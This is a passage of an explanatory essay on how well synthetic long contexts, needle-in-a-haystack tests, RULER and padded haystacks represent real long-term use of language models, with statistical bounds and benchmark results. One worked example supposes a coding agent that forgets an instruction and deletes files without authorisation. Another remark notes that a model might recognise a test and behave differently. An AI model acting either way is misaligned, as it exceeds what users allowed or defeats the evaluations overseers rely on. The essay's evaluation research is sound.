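# Synthetic Long Contexts and Generated Memory as Stand-ins for Real Accumulated Use

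## What builds up in long use, and what a stand-in has to reproduce

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, carries nothing over from one reply to the next. Each time a user sends a message, the software around the model assembles one text, called the context, and the model writes its reply as a continuation of it. The context contains everything the model has to go on, apart from what training fixed in the model itself. Engineers measure its length in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. *You don't need long context* (2026) calls a context long when it would fill a good part of that window, which for recent leading models means roughly 256,000 tokens or more.

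After someone has used the same coding assistant or companion app for a few months, the newest message can be a tiny part of what the model reads. Researchers want to know whether models in that state can still find a fact from the first week, and whether they flatter more or refuse less. Real histories of that length are hard to get, so most tests use substitutes such as padded documents, invented chat logs and language models that simulate users. How well the results apply to real use depends on what the substitutes leave out.

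### What fills a context

The most obvious things that build up are the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) released the complete conversations of ten people with an AI companion, over spans of 36 to 120 days. Of the 27,218 messages, the users wrote 12,795, the companion wrote 14,329, and the app itself posted the few others. So a model wrote more than half of the messages in such a history, and it reads them again as part of its own past.

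When a model does work rather than chat, the largest part of its context is the output of tools, which are programs it can call, for instance to open a file or run a command. Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, analysed 857 sessions (conversations with a start and an end) that one heavy user ran with the coding assistant Claude Code over about four months. Tool results made up 79.4% of the text, the model's writing 12.7% and the user's 7.9%. One user is thin evidence for the exact shares, but *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also found that tool output took the largest share of the context in real runs with Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other recent models, and that this share grew as the run went on.

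Old material tends to stay in the context. The software resends the whole text for every reply, and in Mason's logs the average model call took in about 82,000 tokens and produced 88. In the median session that the user ran directly, a piece of tool output stayed in the context for 84 more turns.

A long conversation eventually fills the context window. Anthropic's essay *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the usual remedy, compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and a fresh context starts from the summary. Claude Code also carries over the five files it opened most recently. The summary replaces the old text, so a detail that seemed unimportant at the time is lost. In Mason's collection, 154 of the 857 sessions were continuations of this kind.

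Memories come from outside the current conversation. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task, can write notes to a file and read them days later. Chat products keep a memory profile, a short summary of the user that the system writes from past chats and inserts into new ones. A conversation that looks new to the user may therefore already contain a paragraph about her that she never typed.

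### Organic context, stand-ins, and two kinds of behaviour

Organic context is context that grew through real use by a real person or in a real task. For example, a woman might keep one chat with an assistant open for two months and ask it about recipes, her son's maths homework and a quarrel with her landlord. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected a modest amount of organic context in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. In their study, 38 students each used a chatbot for two weeks in a single continuous conversation, and these conversations averaged 34,416 tokens.

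A stand-in is context that researchers make to replace organic context in a test. For example, they might have a language model invent the woman with the landlord and write her two months of chats in an afternoon.

Retrieval means finding and repeating information that is present in the context, as when a user asks on which date she reported her broken boiler and the model gives the date. A disposition is how a model tends to act in a kind of situation. If she asks whether she was right to shout at her landlord, the model may take her side regardless or tell her she went too far. A tester can check the boiler date against the text, but no line in the chat contains the answer about the shouting, and the model's response might depend on the whole tone of the past two months. A substitute good enough for the boiler question could easily be useless for the landlord question. Jain and colleagues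 point out that earlier long-context tests mostly measured performance or recall, and did not measure how a user's history changes the model's behaviour.

Researchers use stand-ins because long conversations are private and held by the companies whose products recorded them, and public logs are mostly short. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports a median of two turns in the large collections WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

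### Where a stand-in can differ from real use

A stand-in can get many things wrong at once: the context length, the number of turns, how often the topic changes, the time between sessions, how users write, how much of the text a model wrote, and how much is contradictory or out of date.

Length is the easiest property to match, and test designers usually match it, but an average hides how much users vary. In Jain and colleagues' study, participants accumulated from 4,379 to 116,129 tokens over the same two weeks.

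Two contexts of equal length can have very different numbers of turns. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared real customer-service conversations with ones in which a user simulator, a language model, wrote the customer's messages. The real conversations had a median of three user turns and the simulated ones six. A quarter of the real customers wrote only one message. The simulated conversations were capped at eight turns, so they also lacked the long conversations that make up the top few per cent of real traffic. Message length differed more, with a median of 19 words for real messages and 111 for simulated ones. The comparison covers one simulator setup, and the gap might be smaller with another.

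Topic changes are harder to count, but the companion data give some idea of ordinary talk, which includes greetings, accounts of the day, running jokes, and long stretches in which the user asks for nothing. Only 3.4% of the users' messages depended on anything outside the current thread. When one did, the furthest message it needed was a median of 2,157 messages back. In a generated dialogue, the author writes the conversation around the fact being tested, so nearly every message depends on earlier ones. The 3.4% figure has limits, since two of the ten people supplied 73% of the messages, all ten used the same app, and the counting procedure could miss some references. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would still be far below the share in generated dialogues.

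Real gaps between sessions are irregular. One companion user wrote on all 111 days of the record, and another wrote on 9 days scattered over 36. Generated histories only simulate the passing of time. Behnam and colleagues recount that paid writers for an older dataset of human-written chats were also told to pretend that a few hours or days had gone by.

A model wrote about an eighth of the text in Mason's coding sessions. When a language model invents a whole history, it writes all of the text, including the user's turns. This matters because the model under test then reads a "user" who writes like a model.

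Last, real histories accumulate outdated and contradictory information. A programmer's assistant reads a file in the morning, changes it at noon, and still has the morning's version in its context in the evening. People change jobs, change their minds, and misremember what they said. Scripted histories rarely include such changes and errors. *CUE-Mem* (2026), a test built on twenty invented users, acknowledges that its personalities may be too coherent and that it keeps preferences stable for a year so that each question has one right answer. It therefore leaves out drifting preferences, contradictory statements, corrections and forgetting.

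### How far off can a stand-in be?

Some notation helps here. Let D be the distribution of contexts in real use, so that D(c) is the probability of meeting context c. Let p(c) be the probability that the model shows some behaviour, say flattery, when its context is c. The rate of the behaviour in real use is the average

r(D) = Σ D(c) · p(c),

with the sum running over all contexts. A test with a stand-in draws its contexts from another distribution D′ and so measures r(D′).

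The distance that matters is the total variation distance, written TV(D, D′). It is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one set of contexts, and it equals half the sum of |D(c) − D′(c)|. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they share no contexts at all. The two rates can never differ by more than this distance. To see why, write the gap as

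r(D) − r(D′) = Σ (D(c) − D′(c)) · p(c).

Take the contexts that are more common in real use than in the stand-in. Their differences D(c) − D′(c) are positive and add up to exactly TV(D, D′). The contexts that are more common in the stand-in have negative differences, and because both distributions sum to one, these add up to −TV(D, D′). Each p(c) lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying by it can only shrink a difference. The positive part of the sum therefore lands between 0 and TV(D, D′), the negative part between −TV(D, D′) and 0, and

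|r(D) − r(D′)| ≤ TV(D, D′).

*ThinkSafe* (2026) uses the same argument for scores of a model's responses. If p(c) always lies between a and b, the bound tightens to (b − a) · TV(D, D′), because subtracting a from every p(c) doesn't change the gap. So if a behaviour hardly varies with context, measuring it on almost any stand-in gives nearly the same result as measuring it in real use.

When the distance is close to 1, the bound allows anything. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the extreme case, in which the harmful behaviour occurs only in a set of contexts that makes up nearly all of real use and almost none of the test. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful replies, the rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence, but only for contexts like those in the test. The result sets no limit for real use without an assumption that links the two distributions.

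*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses nearly the same notation and distinguishes error caused by unrepresentative contexts from error caused by tools or other parts of the test setup that work differently from the real product. The bound covers only the error from contexts.

### What a classifier can tell

Nobody can list all contexts with their probabilities, so testers try something indirect: they train a classifier, a program that guesses whether a given context is real or synthetic, and see how often it is right. Show it equal numbers of each. If A is the set of contexts it labels real, its accuracy is

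½ · D(A) + ½ · (1 − D′(A)) = ½ + ½ · (D(A) − D′(A)).

By definition, the difference D(A) − D′(A) can't exceed the total variation distance, so TV(D, D′) ≥ 2 · accuracy − 1. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, the distance is at least 0.6. Accuracy measured on a limited sample can be off by chance, so the bound needs a margin, which *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) calculates with a standard inequality. A measured accuracy of 80% on 1,000 held-out examples means, with 95% confidence, that the true accuracy is at least about 76% and the distance at least 0.52.

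A classifier's failure to tell generated chats from real ones doesn't show that the distance between them is small. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, show that a classifier's accuracy gives the exact distance only if it is the best possible classifier, and nobody knows whether the one at hand is. If it scores 50%, the distance may be zero, or the classifier may have missed a difference. The same is true of human reviewers who can't tell the chats apart. The model under test may well be a better judge than either, so it could recognise the test and change its behaviour even when they see no difference.

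### A worked example

Say that 20% of real contexts contain a memory profile. With a profile the model flatters the user 60% of the time, without one 30%. The true rate is

0.2 · 0.6 + 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.36.

A researcher builds a stand-in that matches real use except that it has no profiles, and measures 30%. The distance between the two distributions is 0.2, so the simple bound allows an error of up to 20 points. The tighter bound is (0.6 − 0.3) · 0.2, or 6 points, which is exactly the error here. A classifier that looks for profiles would correctly label 20% of the real contexts and all of the synthetic ones. Its accuracy would be 60%, which again gives a distance of 0.2. A classifier that looked only at the wording of the chat would score 50% and would not detect the missing profiles.

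In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) writes the risk of a deployed model as a mixture of this same form, with a feature that is rare in testing and common in use. One example is a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and then sold to a driver in a snowy region.

The researcher in the example can correct her estimate without more lifelike chats. She needs to include profiles in some contexts, measure the rate with and without them, and weight the two rates using the real share of 20%. A company could publish that share without releasing any conversations. If she instead put a profile into every context, she would measure 60% and be off by 24 points.

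*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a general form of this idea. It sorts cases into a fixed set of cells and compares only how often test and real use fall into each one. If p(c) varies by at most some small amount ζ within a cell, the two rates differ by at most the distance between the cell frequencies plus ζ. Counting can estimate this distance and, with enough data, show that it is small. No classifier can show that the full distance is small. The hard part is showing that ζ is small, meaning that other differences between cases in the same cell have little effect on behaviour.

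A stand-in has to match only the statistics of real use that the behaviour being tested depends on. Messages of 111 words, for example, do no harm if the behaviour doesn't depend on message length. It is often hard to guess which statistics matter, as two results from the companion data show. Behnam and colleagues compared two simple ways of finding the earlier message that a user's new message depends on. Over the whole test, returning the most recent messages worked 95.9% of the time and word matching 23.6%. When the needed message lay far back, the figures were 2.2% and 24.8%. A stand-in made only of far-back cases would have favoured word matching, which did much worse over the whole test. Behnam and colleagues also gave a model the same ten earlier messages under two different headings. When the heading called them retrieved memories rather than earlier turns of the chat, the model brought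 up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, including in replies to messages that didn't need it.

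## Needle in a haystack and RULER

The simplest stand-in for a long history is a long text with one fact hidden in it. Such a text resembles real use in length but in almost no other way. Model developers have still relied on such tests to show that their models can handle a long context.

### Kamradt's test

*Needle In A Haystack* (Greg Kamradt, 2023) is the version that gave the method its name. The program fills the context to a chosen length with essays by Paul Graham, who writes about start-ups and programming, leaving about 200 tokens free for instructions and the reply. It then inserts one sentence, the needle, at a chosen depth. At a length of 100,000 tokens and a depth of 25%, roughly 25,000 tokens of essays come before the needle and 75,000 after it.

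The needle states that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) reproduces the question asked at the end, "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" Nothing else in the essays is relevant to the question.

Kamradt repeated this over a grid of lengths and depths. His charts, *LLM Context Length Testing*, cover 15 depths and 15 lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens for GPT-4, and 35 depths and 35 lengths up to 200,000 tokens for Claude 2.1. For Claude he spaced the depths unevenly, a fraction of a percentage point apart near the top and bottom of the text and about seven points apart in the middle. GPT-4 graded Claude's answers. The charts colour each cell between red and green according to accuracy.

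GPT-4's recall began to decline at large context lengths when the needle lay between 10% and 50% of the way into the text, and Claude 2.1's fell steadily as the text got longer. Kamradt used one needle and one question throughout, and for GPT-4 he doubled the number of trials only at the larger lengths. Each cell in his heatmaps is therefore based on little data, and the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single cell.

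### What RULER adds

In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that finding one sentence in a long text shows only a superficial grasp of it. Their benchmark has thirteen tasks in four families. A program generates every example, so a tester can set the length and difficulty.

Eight of the tasks test retrieval. The needle is a pair, such as a word and its "special magic number", and the model must return the number when given the word. The easiest version pads the context with the same few sentences about green grass and blue sky, repeated. Harder versions replace the number with a 32-digit identifier, add three other needles with different words, or build the whole context out of other needles. Two others require four answers at once, either four numbers for one word or one number for each of four words.

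One task, variable tracking, covers what Hsieh and colleagues call multi-hop tracing. Two tasks cover aggregation, in which the answer depends on the text as a whole. In the first, the model reads a list of words and must name the ten most common. Those ten appear 30 times each and the others three times each, and a longer context simply has more of the others. In the second, the text consists of invented words whose frequencies follow a steep curve. With N words in all, the word of rank k appears about

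k^(−α) · N / ζ(α)

times, where ζ(α) is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. Hsieh and colleagues set α to 2, turn the top-ranked word into filler, and ask for the next three. Those make up about 15%, 7% and 4% of the text, and the first wrong answer makes up 2.4%. A smaller α flattens the curve and makes the words harder to tell apart.

The last two tasks are question answering. They use two existing datasets, SQuAD and HotpotQA, and hide the paragraphs that contain the answer among random paragraphs from the same dataset.

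### One RULER item

Variable tracking is the easiest to work through by hand. The program picks a number and five variable names, writes five statements, and scatters them in order through the sentences about grass and sky:

    VAR QXB = 48213
    VAR LMD = QXB
    VAR TRW = LMD
    VAR KPA = TRW
    VAR ZEN = KPA

The model is asked which variables have the value 48213, and the right answer is all five. Only the first statement contains the number, so a search for 48213 finds only QXB. The model then has to search for QXB to find LMD, for LMD to find TRW, and so on. Hsieh and colleagues intend this as a minimal version of tracking a character whom a story first calls by name and later calls "she" or "the doctor".

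RULER scores variable tracking by recall, the share of target strings that appear in the output. If the model names only QXB, LMD and TRW, it gets three out of five. Extra names don't lower the score. The standard setting also has only one chain, so a model can get full marks by listing every variable it sees, without following any links. The harder settings, with several chains, would make that list longer, but recall alone would still not penalise it.

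The prompt ends with the start of an answer, which states that five variables hold the value and leaves the model to fill in their names. Hsieh and colleagues add a similar opening to every task to stop models from refusing or explaining instead of answering.

### Effective length

Hsieh and colleagues tested each model on 500 examples of each of the thirteen tasks at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. To measure how long a context a model can really use, they defined its effective length as the longest tested length at which its average score over the tasks is above 85.6%. That threshold is the score of Llama 2 7B, a small older model, at 4,000 tokens.

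The definition is easy to apply but somewhat arbitrary. A version of Llama 3 extended to a million tokens scored 85.4% at 32,000 tokens, so its effective length is 16,000 tokens, but a score 0.3 points higher would have raised it to 32,000.

All seventeen models claimed a context length of at least 32,000 tokens, but only ten had an effective length of 32,000 or more. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed above the threshold for effective length at every length tested. These limits barely showed in scores on the simple needle test. The table lists the seven models that scored above 99% on that test at 128,000 tokens, with their percentage scores on the rest of RULER at the same length.

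| Model | Simple needle | Retrieval (8 tasks) | Aggregation (2 tasks) | All 13 tasks | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 99.6 | 90.9 | 94.4 | over 128K |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 64K |
| GLM4 (9B) | 100.0 | 94.4 | 49.7 | 83.1 | 64K |
| Yi (34B) | 100.0 | 90.2 | 43.4 | 77.3 | 32K |
| LWM (7B) | 100.0 | 83.4 | 29.1 | 65.0 | under 4K |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 99.6 | 78.9 | 39.8 | 66.6 | 64K |
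| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 99.6 | 92.6 | 36.2 | 77.0 | 32K |

Hsieh and colleagues looked more closely at Yi's mistakes. Its score was about 40 points lower when the context was 256,000 tokens of nothing but needles, and it often returned a number from near the right place. In the common-words task at 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of its answers copied the worked example at the top of the prompt, which it never did with short texts. On the question-answering tasks, its score fell towards what it got with no documents.

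RULER also ranked the models by two weighted averages, one favoring long contexts and the other short ones. Qwen2 came fourth under one and ninth under the other. Ideally, RULER says, the weights would come from the lengths people actually use. Weighting by real frequencies could also solve the problem for the researcher with the missing memory profiles, but RULER didn't have those frequencies either.

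### Needles that share no words with the question

In Kamradt's test, the question and the needle share the words "best thing to do in San Francisco", so the model can find the needle by matching those words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by using needles that share as little wording as possible with the question. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden and making the connection when Yuki's sentence is one among thousands.

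The models did well in texts under 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens eleven of them scored less than half as high. Even GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it produces the next one. They argue that attention easily finds repeated words but has a harder time in long texts when there are none.

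Users in long chats rarely repeat their own wording. A man who mentions in March that he has started dialysis may ask in May for a good high-protein dinner. Nothing in the wording of his question matches the earlier remark, but the remark changes what a good answer is.

Such a remark is also short, which makes it even harder to find. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) took questions from biomedicine, general knowledge and mathematics and wrote small, medium and large versions of the evidence for each. The small version contained just enough to answer the question. They surrounded the evidence with about 20,000 tokens of documents that were on topic but did not contain the answer, a length they took from a real multi-agent system. GPT-4o answered 98% of the biomedical questions correctly when shown only the small version. When the evidence was placed among the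 other documents, all seven models did worse with the small version than with the large one, and worse still when the small version came late.

### Predicting other tasks

RULER's word-list tasks are meant to stand in for summarising, and its variable-tracking tasks for following a character. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check this because they lacked realistic long tasks that are easy to score, and they advise against preferring RULER to more realistic tests. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) criticises needle tests because the needle is unrelated to the text around it and so stands out. It asks questions about whole novels instead.

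*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) lists HELMET, a later benchmark, among those with real-world tasks. HELMET ran many models on both synthetic and realistic tasks to test whether performance on one predicts performance on the other. Scores on synthetic tasks like the needle test did not reliably predict scores on realistic ones, and different kinds of task correlated only weakly with each other. At 128,000 tokens nearly every leading model of 2024 had a perfect needle score, so the test could barely distinguish among them. RULER scores did vary, but they put the Llama 3.1 models in an unexpected order. The table above has the same oddity, with the 8-billion-parameter version ten points ahead of the 70-billion one.

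The published RULER scores allow a similar check on a small scale. Eleven of the models claim a window of 128,000 tokens or more. Rank them by retrieval at that length, rank them again by another family, and compare the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Across the 11 models, the Spearman correlation (ρ) between retrieval and aggregation ranks is 0.03, with squared rank differences summing to 214. Qwen2, for example, is last in retrieval and third in aggregation. Between retrieval and question answering, the sum is about 18 and ρ is about 0.9. (The question-answering scores are inferred from the overall average and the scores on the other eleven tasks.) Eleven models is a small sample, and the near-zero correlation between retrieval and aggregation doesn't hold at every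 length, since it is nearer 0.6 at 32,000 tokens. Still, the contrast makes sense because RULER's question answering also requires finding the right paragraph among wrong ones, while aggregation requires a different ability, counting words across the whole text.

### Leading models in 2026

The original test no longer separates good models from each other. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) calls it a simple retrieval task on which models score nearly perfectly, then varies the haystack. Also in 2025, the team behind the vision model Qwen3-VL reported 99.5% on a version padded with video, at up to a million tokens, or about two hours (quoted in Willison 2025).

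Jain and Velingker write that many newer long-context tests are also saturated or not robust, so they built a harder one. In its main form, the model reads about 128,000 tokens of random letter strings and must find five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order. They tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, among others. These models did quite well on several basic versions but much worse as the task got harder. In one harder version, they added eight decoys, each an ordered run with a single pair swapped. In a related task, they asked for every sequence that fits a rule instead of just one. Only one existed, so the right answer stayed the same, but most models lost a lot of accuracy, while Opus 4.6 improved. The 16,000-token output limit may have lowered some models' scores, because checking a long list thoroughly takes a lot of written reasoning.

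Small models still struggle with NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scores 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, while Qwen3-4B scores 30.6% and 4.0%. The paper's own method, which adjusts how the model encodes word positions, raises Qwen2.5-7B's score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa's haystacks to a million characters and requires models to cite the needle along with the answer, so a correct guess is no longer enough.

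### Why a needle score is not a measure of disposition

These tests, however hard, don't measure how a model behaves towards a user. Each question has one right answer, fixed by the text, so the model never has to choose between two reasonable responses. It can't flatter anyone, because no user's feelings or opinions appear in the text. Much of what a model reads in a real chat is its own earlier writing, but a haystack of essays contains none of it, so the tests can't show whether the model sticks to a mistake from last week or agrees a little more each time because it agreed before.

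RULER supplies the beginning of the answer to prevent refusals, which would make the score reflect a model's disposition as well as its recall. Willison (2023), in *6th December 2023*, reports Anthropic's finding that Claude 2.1 scored 27% on the company's own needle test, and 98% when the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" were added to the start of its reply. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs*, the added sentence overcame the model's reluctance to answer from a single sentence that looked out of place. If so, most of the failures were due to disposition, but the test counted them as failures of recall. Alternatively, having to write out the relevant sentence first may help a model find it. Either way, the model could retrieve the information, and 27% was a poor estimate of its recall.

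In the terms of the previous section, the distance between a needle test and real use is practically 1, because no real history consists of start-up essays with one remark about a sandwich inserted, so the bound on the error is useless. Recall scores carry over to real chats only to the extent that recall depends on a few features a haystack can copy, such as length, depth, distractors and shared wording. This is plausible, and experiments like NoLiMa have identified several of those features. There is no comparable reason to think flattery depends on them.

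A model might also make good use of a long context without being able to repeat it exactly. In December 2025 Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, described a model that goes on learning as it reads. Its attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. Anything earlier can affect it only through its weights, the numbers that training normally fixes once and for all. As it reads, it predicts each next token from the ones before and measures its error, the loss ℓ. It then adjusts some of its weights to reduce that error:

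W_t = W_{t−1} − η · ∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1}),

where ∇ℓ_t is the direction in which the loss grows fastest and η sets the size of the step. In practice it makes one adjustment per 1,000 tokens, and only in the last quarter of its layers. Tandon and colleagues also trained the starting weights so that these adjustments would help.

Tandon and colleagues wanted a model to make better use of long contexts without recalling every detail. As the context grew to 128,000 tokens, their 3-billion-parameter model improved at predicting text as much as a model that attends to its whole context. They compare their model to a student who can't remember the first word of a lecture from years ago but still understands the subject better for having attended.

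If such a model can't repeat a needle from early in a long text, a needle test would wrongly suggest that this part of the context barely affects it. The experiment has limits here because the model is small, its design is unusual, and predicting text better is not the same as flattering someone more. Still, a long history could change how a model behaves even if the model can't quote any of it. Ordinary models with full attention can quote much more, but the parts they can quote are not necessarily the parts that affect their behavior.

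### What the tests are good for

Needle tests still have advantages. They are easy to make because a program writes the examples and checks the answers, and they don't use anyone's private messages. They also give the tester full control. Bianchi and colleagues kept the distractors fixed and changed only the size of the needle, so they could attribute the drop to needle size. That would be harder with real conversations, which differ from one another in many ways at once.

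Recall also matters for conduct, because a model can't follow an instruction it has lost track of. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent at nine in the morning never to delete files without asking. By the afternoon the instruction lies 100,000 tokens back, under a pile of tool output. Say, for illustration, that the agent loses track of it 5% of the time and then deletes something in 40% of those cases, while an agent that has the instruction in view deletes something 1% of the time. The rate of unauthorised deletions is

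0.05 · 0.40 + 0.95 · 0.01 = 0.0295,

or about 3%, and two thirds of it comes from forgetting. Better recall alone could cut the misconduct to a third, without any change in what the agent is inclined to do. A tester who looked only at the deletions might well blame its character.

A needle test would probably underestimate that 5%, though, because it ends with a question that points to the needle. In the afternoon, the agent has to remember the rule about deleting files without being asked, when a folder of old files is in its way. NoLiMa comes closer to this than Kamradt's test because its questions don't repeat the needle's words, but they still prompt the model to look for something.

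## Changing the padding: effects on recall and on refusal

Needle tests use padding to make a text longer, on the assumption that the padding's content hardly matters. In 2025 two groups tested that assumption by changing the padding while keeping the task the same. Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, measured recall. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI agents carried out tasks and how often they refused harmful ones.

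### Chroma's haystacks

Chroma's researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on haystacks made from Paul Graham's essays or from research papers. They tested each combination of needle and haystack at eight lengths and eleven needle positions. The needle's position made no notable difference.

They first varied how closely the needle resembled the question. For the essays they asked "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" and wrote eight needles that answered it in different words. They measured the resemblance with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The essay needles scored from 0.445 to 0.775 out of a maximum of 1. In short texts the better language models found even the least similar needles. As the texts grew, accuracy fell faster for the less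 similar ones.

Next they tested distractors, using a needle close in meaning to the question. The needle said the classmate's tip was to write every week. One distractor gave a professor's best tip, another the classmate's worst tip, and another a tip from a high school classmate. A single distractor lowered the scores, four lowered them further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. When the models failed, Claude models tended to reply that the text held no answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently. A recall test counts both as failures, as it did with Claude 2.1's reluctance to answer.

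The researchers tested whether a needle is harder to find when it fits its surroundings by putting needles about writing into the research papers and needles about search technology into the essays. Models found the out-of-place needles more easily in the essays. Fit made almost no difference in the papers, although the two sets of needles differed more there in how well they matched the text (0.654 against 0.394, compared with 0.529 against 0.368 in the essays). The researchers acknowledge that two topics are too few to establish a general rule.

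In their last comparison, the researchers shuffled the sentences of each haystack, which kept the topic but lost the argument. All 18 models did better on the shuffled text. This was the strangest result, since one would expect a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay, and they don't know why it happened. Two haystacks with the same sentences and length can therefore give different recall scores, and few designers of stand-ins would think to match sentence order.

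These results suit the company's business, since customers who distrust long contexts have a reason to buy software that picks out the relevant passages. But the company published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

### Length or competition

Chroma's researchers attribute the decline mainly to length, because the question and needle stayed the same while the text grew. But they had chosen each question to fit a common theme of its haystack, which for the essays was writing, so a longer haystack also contained more passages about writing that competed with the needle.

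Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the effect of length from that of competing content in five small open models. The needle was a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." The padding was either unrelated material (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or more sentences of the same form, giving codes for various things. With unrelated padding, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept at least 96% accuracy up to 32,000 tokens. With sentences of the same form, it scored between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and beyond.

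Attention offers an explanation. The share of a model's attention that goes to the needle is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j)),

where s* is the needle's attention score and the sum runs over the scores s_j of everything else. Suppose the needle has a weight e^(s*) of 100 and each of 32,000 unrelated tokens a weight of 0.001. Together the unrelated tokens weigh 32, so the needle keeps 100/132 of the attention, or 76%. Three near-copies with a weight of 90 each cut its share to 100/402, or 25%. In Liu's 126,473 trials, the logarithm of the needle's share explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in how much a model lost, depending on the model. The logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%.

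Most of that loss came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. As Liu describes the contexts, nothing marks one of the codes as the right one, so part of the loss comes from guessing that even a perfect reader would have to do. The result for unrelated padding doesn't have this problem, though it comes from one simple task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, however, padding with 4,096 tokens of blank space cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%.

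Earlier work by Du and colleagues tried to add length without content. They hid the padding from the model's attention but still counted its tokens, so the relevant text stayed just as far away, and they attributed the drop in accuracy to length. When Liu did this in the secret-code task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 points of accuracy, while the same padding left visible did not reduce its accuracy. Training never includes such long gaps in positions, so hidden padding, like other kinds of padding, has effects of its own.

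Newer and larger models are also sensitive to what surrounds a question. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added irrelevant text to standard test questions and measured how much the answers changed. Made-up words had more effect than random tokens, web pages or earlier questions on MMLU-Pro, but less than any of them on SimpleQA. As the made-up text grew from 10 to 10,000 tokens, its effect kept growing on GPT-5.4 but levelled off after 100 tokens on GPT-5.5.

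*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) varied only the layout of facts about 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of the questions correctly when the facts were in plain lines and 87% when they were in prose or tables, although the plain version used the fewest tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 did best with the plain version at 512,000 tokens. Each figure is based on 60 answers, which is enough to trust the gap for Haiku but not the exact ranking of the layouts.

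### Distractors that a search picked

In practice, much of what fills a context comes from a search, which selects text that resembles the question. *Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses search results this way in a test called HaystackCraft. The test has 500 questions with answers in Wikipedia, some of which require combining up to four articles. Each context contains the articles needed for the answer, plus the other articles that a search method ranked highest, up to 128,000 tokens in total.

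All twelve models in this part of the study did worse as the context grew, and how much worse depended on the search method used to choose the articles. One method matched shared words and the other used embeddings to match meaning. For eleven of the twelve models, the articles chosen by meaning did more harm at the longer lengths. Re-ranking the results by the links between articles, much as Google's original algorithm ranked web pages, made the contexts easier, with the largest gain, 44%, for Llama 3.1 70B. The needed articles were in the context either way, so the gain must come from milder distractors or from the order, since articles appeared in order of rank and a better ranking moves the needed ones towards the front. In a separate comparison, Gemma 3 and one family of Qwen models did better with ranked than with random order, while other models showed mixed effects or did worse.

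Li and colleagues also let eight models rewrite the question and search again, for two or three rounds. Scores generally fell with each extra round, even for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. GPT-5 mini matched GPT-5 in a single round but did far worse over multiple rounds. Scores fell because an early mistake led to a worse search and so to worse articles, an effect that padding prepared in advance can't reproduce.

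### Padding an agent's task

Hadeliya and colleagues used AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks with harmless counterparts and simulated tools. They chose the easiest version of its 44 tasks, which includes step-by-step instructions, so that failures would more likely come from the padding than from task difficulty. They scored how much of each task an agent completed and had another model judge whether the agent had refused.

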